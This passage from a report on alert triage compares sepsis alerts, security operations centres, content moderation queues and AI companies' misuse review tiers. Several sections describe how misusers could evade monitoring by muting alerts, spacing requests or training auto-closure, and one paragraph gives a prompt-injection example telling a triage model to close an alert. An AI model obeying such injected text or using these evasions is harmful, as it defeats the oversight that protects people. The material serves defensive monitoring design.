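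Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's ability to rank patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They attribute the drop to false alerts that patients often trigger early on, before developing sepsis, which silence the alert that would have come at the right time. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that repeat alerts are a burden. However, a fixed period of silence is a crude way to remove them. Allowing a new alert during that period if the score rises markedly might keep most of the benefit, though neither study tested this.

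Both studies measured how well the score predicts sepsis. Neither tested whether patients do better when doctors receive the alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the model ran silently, so no doctor saw its alerts.

### What carries over to misuse review

The most important difference is that patients, unlike misusers, do not adapt to evade alarms. A hospital can study last year's alerts and safely switch off the useless ones, but an AI company that did the same might give misusers a way to avoid detection. Silencing repeat alerts is also riskier for an AI company, because someone could deliberately trigger a flag with a harmless conversation, wait for a reviewer to dismiss it, and send the harmful request while alerts on the account are muted.

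Clinicians also receive alerts while they are doing something else. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. To heed a drug warning, a doctor also has to reconsider a decision they have just made. A misuse reviewer's job, by contrast, is to read flagged conversations, and the reviewer has no stake in the user's request. Hospital override rates therefore probably exaggerate how often reviewers would dismiss a good flag. They may be a better guide to how a specialist would react to being paged during other work.

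Doctors usually know far more about the patient than the software does. They may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years or will stop one of them tomorrow, which is why so many of their overrides are justified. Reviewers often have only the conversation and can't ask the user what the request was for. A reviewer's dismissal is therefore weaker evidence that a flag was wrong than a doctor's override is. Leuven's practice of having someone else check overrides would be at least as useful in misuse review, but the second reviewer would need more information to do much better than the first, such as the account's other conversations.

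## Security operations centres: interviews, surveys and tests of alert ranking

Some companies run their own security operations centre (SOC) to watch their networks for attacks, and others pay a provider that watches many customers' networks at once.

### From a detection rule to an investigator

An alert starts with a detection rule, such as one that fires after repeated failed logins from a single address. Security tools apply hundreds or thousands of these rules and send the resulting alerts to a central system, which stores them with other logs and combines related alerts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, first-line analysts do the initial triage, second-line analysts investigate incidents, and third-line analysts hunt for hidden threats. A first-line analyst typically looks up the user, the machine and what else happened around the same time, then closes the alert or escalates it.

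Wrongly closing an alert is harder to correct than wrongly escalating one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) note in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that the first line dismisses can continue unnoticed. An unnecessary escalation wastes an investigator's time, but the investigator will probably notice the mistake.

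### What analysts call a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC staff and then interviewed 21 at seven centres, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and two disagreed. In the interviews, analysts used "false positive" to mean either a false alarm or a benign trigger. A false alarm fires when nothing relevant to security has happened. A benign trigger fires when a rule correctly detects what it was written to find, but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at a company that knowingly runs them. One interviewee thought that most alerts were benign triggers.

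Engineers can often fix a false alarm by rewriting the rule. But if they rewrote the Java rule to stop flagging old versions, companies that want to know about those versions would no longer be alerted. Similarly, a misuse classifier that flags a toxicologist's question about nerve agents has recognised the subject correctly, and training it to ignore such questions would also hide the dangerous ones. Reviewers should therefore have one code for content that the classifier misread and another for risky content with a legitimate purpose. If they record both as false positives, nobody can tell whether to retrain the classifier or give reviewers more information about users.

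Analysts' verdicts depend heavily on what they know about the network. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Verdicts also depend on incentives. Analysts at outside providers tend to pass doubtful alerts on to the customer because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Some centres judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Alahmadi and colleagues reached their small sample through senior managers, so the interviews are better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are.

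Analysts may reach the right verdict without being able to justify it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 employees of one SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but they rarely justified them correctly. The reasons that misuse reviewers type into a form may also be a poor guide to how they decided, and poor material for training new reviewers.

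### Where the familiar figures come from

The claim that 99% of security alerts are false often rests on a paper by Alahmadi and colleagues (2022). The paper's title quotes one interviewee's description of the volume of alerts, and the paper adds that most of those alerts were benign triggers. Answers to its survey varied widely. One participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) cite the paper as empirical evidence of false-positive rates near 99%. In the same paragraph, they cite industry reports that 40% to 45% of alerts are false. One of those reports is from Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software.

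Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, repeat another popular figure, that SOCs ignore 62% of all alerts. They take it from an earlier study without explaining what counted as ignoring an alert, or whether the figure came from counting alerts or from asking people to estimate. Orca's 2022 survey also produced a figure of 62%, but according to Security Magazine, this was the share of respondents who said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover.

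Several other figures come from vendors. The complaints about false alarms in Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* come from a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. Vectra AI's *What We Learned from Analyzing Millions of Alerts* reports that fewer than 0.1% of detections are real threats, but the company's own AI agents sorted them. Bitdefender, another security vendor, reports results from a survey by the Ponemon Institute and Devo, which also sells security software. These companies profit from concern about alert overload, which doesn't prove their figures wrong but is a reason to look for independent ones.

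The best independent count is even lower than Vectra's. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day. It is the source of the 0.01% estimate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, which would mean about eight alerts a day were linked to a true attack. A centre with different rules could have a very different rate. The paper's distinction between attacks and attempts is also useful for misuse teams, because a user whose request the model refused got no help from it but may well try again.

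### The Target breach

The 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, is a standard example of an alert that nobody acted on. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. It raised a high-risk alert about software that attackers had planted to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

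The case shows that a correct, high-severity alert can pass first-line triage and still lead to no response. An operator should therefore check what happens to alerts both before and after escalation. One case can't show how often this happens, because nobody writes accounts of the alerts that a team rightly ignored. It also doesn't show that alert fatigue was the cause. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest only that the security team may have been sceptical of the alert. To judge whether the team was careless, one would need to know how many similar alerts it received that month and how many were real.

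The decision to switch off automatic deletion is also hard to judge in hindsight, because an account of the breach includes the harm that deletion might have prevented but not the disruption it might have caused on other days. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automated decisions because a wrong one can disrupt the business.

### Adding up weak signals

Some attacks never produce a convincing alert. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic all have innocent explanations. If all three occur on one machine within a day, malware may be sending out data. Risk-based alerting, which dates from 2018, tries to catch such combinations. Uetz and colleagues describe the usual version, which works as follows:

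1. A central system collects the alerts from every tool without sending each one to an analyst.
2. A rule gives each alert a risk score, often based on its severity.
3. The system raises the score if the machine or user is especially important, such as a server that controls logins for the whole network.
4. Another rule adds up the scores for each machine or user over a set period, or counts the different kinds of alert. If the total passes a threshold, analysts get a single alert.

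Weak signals add up quickly if they are independent. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is harmful, and that each of three signals is 20 times as common among harmful accounts as among harmless ones. One signal raises the chance of harm to 0.2%, two raise it to 3.8%, and all three raise it to 44%. The calculation fails if the signals have a common innocent cause, as when a biology student sets off the same classifier 30 times.

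Heavy use causes a similar problem. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an account that has 100 conversations a month gets a false flag about once every ten months, while a business account with 100,000 gets about 100 a month. An operator that only adds up each account's flags will fill its top tier with its largest customers, so it should also account for volume of use.

### Testing five hypotheses about risk

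Companies that adopted risk-based alerting have reported large gains, including an 80% fall in the number of alerts, but Uetz and colleagues knew of no systematic test before their own in September 2026. They used eight sets of labelled alerts from five environments. One set combined real activity on a company's servers with a simulated attack, and the others came from test networks with simulated users. The researchers scored each alert on five hypotheses about what marks a real attack, then combined the scores in a weighted average. For each set, they used the average of the weights that worked best on the other seven, to avoid tuning and testing on the same alerts.

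The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What raises an alert's score | Period considered | Average AUROC | Datasets above chance | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity of the rule | None | 0.72 | 6 of 8 | 12% |
| Many alerts from the same machine or address | 1 minute | 0.81 | 7 of 8 | 24% |
| Many different kinds of alert from it | 1 hour | 0.87 | 8 of 8 | 44% |
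| A rare kind of alert | 1 day | 0.48 | 3 of 8 | 10% |
| Alerts at irregular intervals | 1 day | 0.57 | 5 of 8 | 10% |
| Weighted combination | Mixed | 0.92 | 8 of 8 | – |

Ranking by the variety of alerts worked better than ranking by their number, as one would expect if different kinds of alert are closer to independent evidence than repeats of one kind. Ranking by rarity did no better than chance on average, partly because some attacks, such as web server scans, set off the same rule hundreds of times.

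In the dataset with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who read the top 10% ranked by combined score would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 if the alerts were ranked by severity. Even with the combined score, about 95% of the alerts the analyst read would be false.

The combination's average of 0.92 depends on using alerts from both before and after the one being scored, so with a one-hour period an analyst would wait half an hour for an alert's final score. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. A half-hour delay is acceptable in a queue that reviewers read the same day, but too long for a tier that pages someone.

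The datasets also differ from misuse traffic. Four of them cover less than two hours, and in one of those, 98% of the alerts were true. A method can do well on such data and still be unable to find one harmful account among 10,000.

### Triage systems that learn from analysts

Experts write the rules for risk-based alerting, so it needs no training data. Other systems learn from what analysts did with earlier alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one at Sophos, a company that monitors networks for its customers. AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation. The most important input is how often analysts recently investigated the same kind of alert for the same customer, but AACT also uses their decisions across all customers. If the predicted chance is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before an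 analyst sees it.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category, and estimated that AACT missed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. If 13% of all alerts deserved investigation, roughly the share in an earlier six-month dataset, AACT wrongly closed about 5,500. In all but two cases, the same security event also produced an alert that AACT kept open.

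*That Escalated Quickly*, a Sophos paper by Gelman, Taoufiq and colleagues (2023), describes an earlier system that also learned from analysts' actions. On real data, the system cut response time for incidents that needed action by 22.9%, and the number of alerts an analyst had to investigate within an incident by 14%. The paper gives the weekly load as hundreds of millions of events, tens of thousands of triggered rules and a thousand incidents.

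| System | Data | Workload removed | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | Live use at Sophos | 61% of all alerts | 1.36% |
| AACT | Simulated networks | 95% of all alerts | 9.0% |
| Past rate for that kind of alert | Simulated networks | 95% of all alerts | 12.4% |
| *That Escalated Quickly* | Real-world data | 54% of false positives | 4.9% |

The workload figures for the two systems are not directly comparable, because one is a share of all alerts and the other a share of false positives. Each row also reflects one cut point, and a stricter or looser one would change both numbers. The third row is a reason for caution when buying such a system, because on the simulated networks, looking up how often a kind of alert had been malicious did nearly as well as the full model.

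Sophos (2026) reports that AI now closes 52% of the cases in its monitoring service without human intervention, and that its automated responses take 89 seconds. Neither figure measures how many real threats the AI closes by mistake.

### Learning analysts' mistakes

A model trained on analysts' decisions learns their mistakes too. AACT missed two incidents entirely, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Analysts also judged the sample behind the 1.36% miss rate, so that figure leaves out any attacks they failed to recognise. Suppose they fail to recognise 100 of every 1,000 alerts that belong to real attacks. AACT would close about 12 of the 900 that they recognise and perhaps all of the other 100. Its true miss rate would then be about 11%, although the measured rate would still be 1.36%.

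Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. If analysts wrongly close one in ten alerts of a kind they normally investigate, the investigation rate for that kind falls slightly and the model still ranks it high. If they habitually close every alert of some kind, the model learns to close them too. Analysts then see that kind only in the sample, where they are likely to repeat the mistake. Showing them the model's score for the sampled alerts would make this worse, because people strongly tend to follow a machine's suggestion.

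Turcotte and colleagues keep AACT's own decisions out of its training data. They also propose giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts, and to kinds of alert on which several analysts agree. Their best protection probably comes from customers, who report most of the mislabelled alerts, so the team can correct them before the model is next trained. Misuse teams get much less help of this kind, because the victim of a scam seldom knows which chatbot wrote the message, whereas a company that suffers a break-in may eventually discover it and complain to its security provider.

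### Triage by language models

Tsegai and colleagues tested language models that could search the surrounding logs for more evidence, as an analyst would, before deciding on an alert. The test used 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack on a simulated company network, 225 of them related to the attack. Using each of five common methods of organising their reasoning, the models missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. They often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. With four of the five methods, they dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records. Self-checking made matters worse in one method, where the model corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

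Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. Some gather evidence and propose a verdict, another challenges it without sharing their reasoning context, and a judge decides. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can request another round of searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were related to the attack.

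This result is less impressive than it looks, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and caused no false escalations. Nobody would know to do this in advance, but a simple model could learn it from a few labelled examples. When Uetz and colleagues used the same attack scenario, severity alone ranked the alerts from one of its tools with an AUROC of 0.99. The test is therefore better evidence of how language models fail at triage than of how well AIDA would work on another network.

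A model that triages misuse would also have to read text written by the person under suspicion, and that text could contain instructions meant to take control of the model. Wei and colleagues list this attack, called prompt injection, among the weaknesses of their triage system. For example, a misuser could end a harmful conversation with an instruction for the triage model to close the alert.

### Whether better rankings help analysts

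Most of these tests measure a system's decisions or rankings, not how well people work with them. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter, with data on how analysts used a new ranking in Microsoft's security software. Across 473,000 daily queues, analysts interacted with alert details 5.8% more and opened them 17.5% more often than when the software sorted incidents by severity. The incidents at the top were probably more worth opening, but people may also click on whatever a system puts first, and extra clicks don't show that analysts stopped more attacks.

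There is even less evidence on the effects of showing analysts calibrated scores and cost-based advice. Chowdhury and Tanvir used simulated analysts, and they propose a follow-up in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with three different displays. The follow-up would measure missed attacks and decision times, since click counts are not a substitute for either.

### Accounts, adversaries and rare cases

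In both security alerts and misuse flags, true cases are rare, opponents adapt, and the evidence is often spread over many events. Eckhoff and colleagues give the example of repeated password failures, which are much more suspicious if the same user then logs in from an unusual place. Their method links alerts that share an address, machine or username, then drops links between alerts that are too far apart in time. A misuse team could similarly examine a month of chemistry questions from one account, none of which would justify a review on its own. To catch someone who spreads the questions over several accounts, the team would have to link accounts by shared payment details or devices. Eckhoff and colleagues warn that a proxy server's address can falsely link unrelated systems. A university's address could likewise falsely link thousands of students.

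Attackers can exploit any fixed period over which a system adds up signals. Uetz and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave long gaps between steps or create a noisy distraction elsewhere. They still expect evasion to be difficult because one step often sets off several rules. A harmful question to a chatbot may set off only one classifier, so spacing out questions probably works better there.

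Attackers can train an alert system to ignore certain activity more easily on a chatbot than inside a company's network. Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk for AACT, because an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity until analysts labelled it benign. Each attempt inside a company's network also risks exposing the attacker. On a chatbot, anyone can open an account and send hundreds of borderline but innocent requests, so a team monitoring for misuse should be slower to let past dismissals close new flags automatically.

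## Content moderation: studies and published figures on review queues

Large platforms sort posts much as the three-action rule would. Software removes a post at once if its score is very high, sends it to a reviewer if the score falls in a middle band, and leaves it up if the score is low. YouTube says on its help pages that its systems usually only flag content, which a trained reviewer evaluates before the company acts. The reviewer can remove a video, restrict it to adults, or leave it up if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. The classifier may have recognised the content correctly each time, so a more accurate score would not determine which action to take.

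The middle band of scores takes a lot of work to review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), every quarter reviewers clear millions of videos that automated systems flagged first.

Platforms order their review queues by some mix of likelihood, severity and reach. Google's Content Safety API, which looks for child abuse images, gives higher review priority to images that are more likely to be abusive, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. The guide recommends human review for signals that are high in either confidence or severity, so an unlikely but serious case can also reach a reviewer. Facebook's simulator, described earlier, also accounts for reach, using predicted views. Of two equally severe posts, one with a 5% chance of being harmful and 200,000 expected views should come before one with a 60% chance and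 1,000 views. Reach matters much less for a conversation with an AI model, which usually has one reader.

### Which comments a moderator should see

Reviewers who always start with the highest scores may waste their time if the platform removes high-scoring posts anyway. A reviewer who reads a comment scored 0.99 will nearly always agree with the software, so the review rarely changes the outcome.

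Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways to fill a fixed number of review slots. One sends moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sends the comments with the highest uncertainty, which they calculate as p × (1 − p), where p is the score. This is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The model decides all the remaining comments alone. To measure how well the two work together, Kivlichan and colleagues use

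joint accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If a model is right 92% of the time and moderators review 10% of the comments, the joint accuracy of model and moderators is 96% when the model would have got 40% of the reviewed comments wrong, and 93% when it would have got only 10% of them wrong.

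The researchers trained several models on Wikipedia discussion comments, of which about 10% were toxic, and tested them both there and on comments from news sites, of which about 2.5% were toxic. Moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty gave a better joint result throughout than choosing them by toxicity score, measured by a version of AUROC that counts the moderators' corrections. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty helped more than any change to the model, raising review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points but joint AUROC by only about 0.01. Choosing by toxicity became the more efficient method when moderators reviewed a large share of comments, and it did so at a smaller share on the news comments.

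The uncertainty rule is a special case of the three-action rule. A review is most valuable where the software's two options, removing and leaving alone, have equal expected costs. That point is a 50% chance of harm if a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, but 9.1% in the earlier example, where a miss costs 5,000 and a wrongful block 500. A misuse team that copied the uncertainty rule unchanged would therefore send its reviewers cases that are too likely to be harmful and leave too many doubtful ones to the software. The rule also makes no sense for an operator that never blocks anything without a person's approval, because reviewers would see the most obvious cases last. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such a platform could try reviewing a mixture of high-toxicity and high-uncertainty comments.

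The moderators in this study were simulated and never made mistakes, which probably exaggerates the advantage. Some comments score near 0.5 because people disagree about whether they are toxic, and a real moderator's decision on those would be less conclusive than the study assumes.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. The plain model's AUROC fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news comments, but its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. A model that labeled every news comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate.

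### YouTube without its reviewers

In 2020, the pandemic forced platforms to work with far fewer moderators. YouTube let its systems remove more videos without review. It says the alternative was to limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle. The table combines removal counts from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* with appeal counts from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last three rows are calculated from those counts.

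| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals became less accurate, as YouTube had expected, but the figures don't show by how much. At least 1.4% of the second quarter's removals were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would be about 50%, or 5.7 million videos. The actual share is probably well below that, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But the owners of wrongly removed videos also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against an account)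 for most videos removed without review.

YouTube's strike policy was a sensible use of tiers. YouTube required a higher probability of a violation to penalise a video's owner than to remove the video, and without human review it issued a strike only when it had very high confidence. It also used different cut points for different harms, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than elsewhere. Removals in those two areas more than tripled.

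Facebook was also short of reviewers at the time but seems to have made the opposite choice from YouTube. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, citing Protocol, reports that Facebook and Instagram's removals fell by almost half for child sexual abuse content and by 79% for suicide-related content. In theory, a shortage of reviewers justifies both blocking more content automatically and ignoring more of it, and each company relied heavily on one of these options.

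Neither result isolates the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube changed its cut points at the same time and what people uploaded probably changed during lockdowns. The counts also don't show which company chose better, because nobody outside YouTube knows how many of its 5.8 million additional removals were harmful videos it would otherwise have missed.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

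The fullest recent disclosure is the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material. A model card describes how a model works, how well it performs and where it fails. OpenAI released the classifier in November 2026 and offers it free to organisations it approves. ROOST, which makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

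Platforms usually catch known abuse images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with fingerprints of verified material. The classifier is for images that nobody has catalogued yet. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image would be about twice as likely to be abusive. This follows from the first estimate, because if the number of correct flags stays the same while the total falls to 52%, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. That could mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%, and a review team would need to know which.

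The comparison holds the detection rate fixed and looks for the fewest flags, as when choosing a cut point under a limit on misses. This suits a harm that nobody wants to put a value on, but it takes the old tool's detection rate as the standard. If the old tool found 70% of abusive images, the new one would find about 70% at the matching cut point. An operator with enough reviewers could instead keep the same number of flags and use the new tool's better ranking to find more abuse.

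Three early partners each reported a different measure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel abuse material. This is the precision of a top tier, and flags with lower scores were presumably right less often. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's ban rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of material.

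A precision of 72% is high for a rare harm, but it doesn't by itself justify acting without a reviewer. Using the earlier costs for a missed harm and a review, automatically blocking a tier with that precision is cheaper than reviewing it only if a wrongful block costs less than about 1,300. Deleting a harmless picture might cost less than that, but reporting an innocent person to the authorities for child abuse would surely cost far more.

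An operator should also not expect 72% on its own service. ROOST notes that precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, and the lower base rate is a large part of the reason. For example, a classifier with 85% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 99.9% when half of the images are abusive but only 7.8% when 1 in 10,000 is.

Running hash matching first lowers the base rate further, because it removes known abuse images before the classifier runs. Harmless images also differ between services, so the false-positive rate will not stay at 0.1% everywhere. A photo-storage company has millions of family pictures of children at the beach, while an image generator may have few of these but many images of synthetic adults who look young. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested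 it on video.

### One cut point for groups with different scores

The model card also breaks down the results by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues add that these results depend on the test set being true to life. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST.

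A shared cut point produces such a gap whenever abusive images from one group tend to get lower scores. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. A recall of 85% in one group and 61.3% in another then means that the second group's curve sits 0.75 standard deviations lower. The remedy depends on what happens to harmless images:

- If the second group's harmless images also score 0.75 standard deviations lower, the classifier separates the two kinds equally well in both groups. A lower cut point for the second group would give it the same recall and the same false-positive rate as the first.
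- If harmless images score the same in both groups, the classifier is worse at recognising abuse in the second group. Lowering that group's cut point enough to reach 85% recall would raise its false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 1%.

In the first case, the second group's harmless images trigger only about a sixteenth as many false flags as the first group's at the shared cut point, so reviewers would find the second group's flags unusually reliable. An operator that checked only precision might conclude that the classifier worked especially well for the children it was failing. Recalibrating the scores within each group would fix this case. The second case needs a better classifier, probably trained on more varied data.

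Separate cut points require the operator to sort images of children by race before deciding which to review. Many people would object to that, and the sorting would introduce errors. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Lowering the shared cut point for everyone avoids the sorting. In the second case above, lowering it by 0.75 standard deviations would raise the second group to 85% and the first to about 96%, but would produce nearly ten times as many false flags in both. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* suggests that a team that knows its classifier is weak on some kinds of imagery can help route that content to human review. The team could select images by features such as poor lighting, if those explain the low scores, without recording race.

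### What it costs reviewers to look

Each additional flag takes reviewer time, and some require the reviewer to look at disturbing material. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material, and note that abuse images revictimise the children in them each time someone views them. OpenAI's guide recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers, and tools that limit unnecessary exposure.

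The three-action rule can include this cost. If seeing a harmful item adds a cost of 500 to the 5 for the review itself in the earlier example, the cut point between ignoring and reviewing rises only slightly, from 0.11% to 0.125%, because almost everything near it is harmless. The cut point for automatic blocking falls from 49.5% to 33%, because reviewers don't have to see items that are blocked automatically. The 500 is invented, and an operator would have trouble estimating the real figure, but a different figure would move the cut points in the same directions.

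Automatic blocking does less to protect reviewers from child abuse images. According to ROOST, OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations whose staff can check the flags and send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. Hash matching protects reviewers better because someone has already verified the original image.

A more precise classifier can make the job worse for each reviewer. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the new tool sends reviewers the same number of abusive images among about half as many flags. Someone who works at the same pace for the same hours would see nearly twice as many abusive images a day. Halving the team would concentrate the exposure on the remaining reviewers, but an operator can avoid this by keeping the team and shortening each person's time in the queue. Some remedies for inattention also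 increase exposure. Planting known targets in the queue helped volunteers find rare items in the laboratory, but here it would mean showing reviewers more abuse.

### What company figures leave out

Most published figures are counts of actions a platform took. The number of removals rises when there is more harmful content, when a classifier improves and when a company lowers its cut points, and the count alone doesn't show which of these happened. ROOST similarly says that child abuse reports may increase as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Appeals can't replace an audit sample for measuring what a platform misses, because they concern only content the platform acted on.

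Companies also seldom say how the software and the reviewers divide the work. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook's enforcement report for late 2019 and early 2020 did not explain how its automated tools and human reviewers relate to each other, what materials it used to train either, or how it defined hate speech. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a fall in removals came from the classifier, the cut points or the reviewers. An operator looking for a system to copy would also want to know the precision of each band, the waiting time in each queue and the number of flagged items that nobody reviewed.

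OpenAI's model card is more useful than most such reports because it includes a result that reflects badly on the company. Rodriguez and colleagues write that developers of other child abuse classifiers don't publish model cards, so nobody can check whether those products miss even more images of Black children.

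## AI companies: how misuse flags reach reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic have described many of the actions that their misuse classifiers can trigger. For chat traffic, neither has published its cut points, the precision of each tier, the number of reviewers or how long flags wait for review. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the cut points are sensible.

### OpenAI's graded responses

OpenAI describes its tiers most fully in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build products on its models. According to the guide, classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, and the company currently restricts users for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

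| Action | Trigger | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed reply | A possible violation | One user, while further checks run |
| Stopped reply | The further checks fail | One user, who sees no text at all |
| Blocked user | A high-confidence violation | One user, on all future requests |
| Error and warning email | Repeated high-risk requests | The developer's organisation |
| Loss of access to GPT-5 | High-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days | The developer's organisation |

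A delay is a mild penalty, so it can start at a low score. In the cost example, a human review costs 5 and is worthwhile above a 0.11% chance of harm. If a delay with an automated check cost 1 and caught as many harms, it would be worthwhile above 0.022%.

Blocking a user requires a much higher cut point because OpenAI cannot currently reverse a block. If 95% of blocks were correct, one in 20 blocked users would be innocent and could regain access only by opening a new account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

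OpenAI needs to tell a developer's users apart to block just one of them, so it asks developers to attach a safety identifier to each request. This code stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal who they are. The identifiers are optional, but without them OpenAI may have to act against the whole organisation for one person's misuse. The week's notice gives a business time to find that person, who can continue the misuse in the meantime unless the other checks stop the replies first. The guide mentions no human reviewer at any of these steps, although OpenAI does use reviewers for threats of violence.

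### Anthropic's fast and slow checks

Under its stricter safety standard for more capable models, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers to block dangerous uses and more powerful offline classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards. A real-time check has to be fast and use little compute because the user is waiting. An offline check can use a larger model and run for longer, but the user already has the answer, so a flag can only lead to steps such as warning or banning the user, making a referral, or improving the classifier.

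Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, such as an influence operation made up of thousands of posts that each look ordinary. To find it, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This lets a small team cover far more traffic and read less private text, but if the first summary leaves out an important detail, anyone relying on later summaries will miss it. Anthropic's investigators also look for unusual spikes in account activity and follow hacker forums.

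The published results of this work are case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so they give little idea of what reviewers usually see. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company penalize users by warning them or by throttling, limiting, suspending or ending their access.

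Anthropic can't monitor conversations offline when a customer doesn't let it keep them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a service for such customers that entered public testing in November 2026. It flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The customer's staff presumably have to read what it flags, so the customer needs its own tiers and reviewers.

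### Self-assessment

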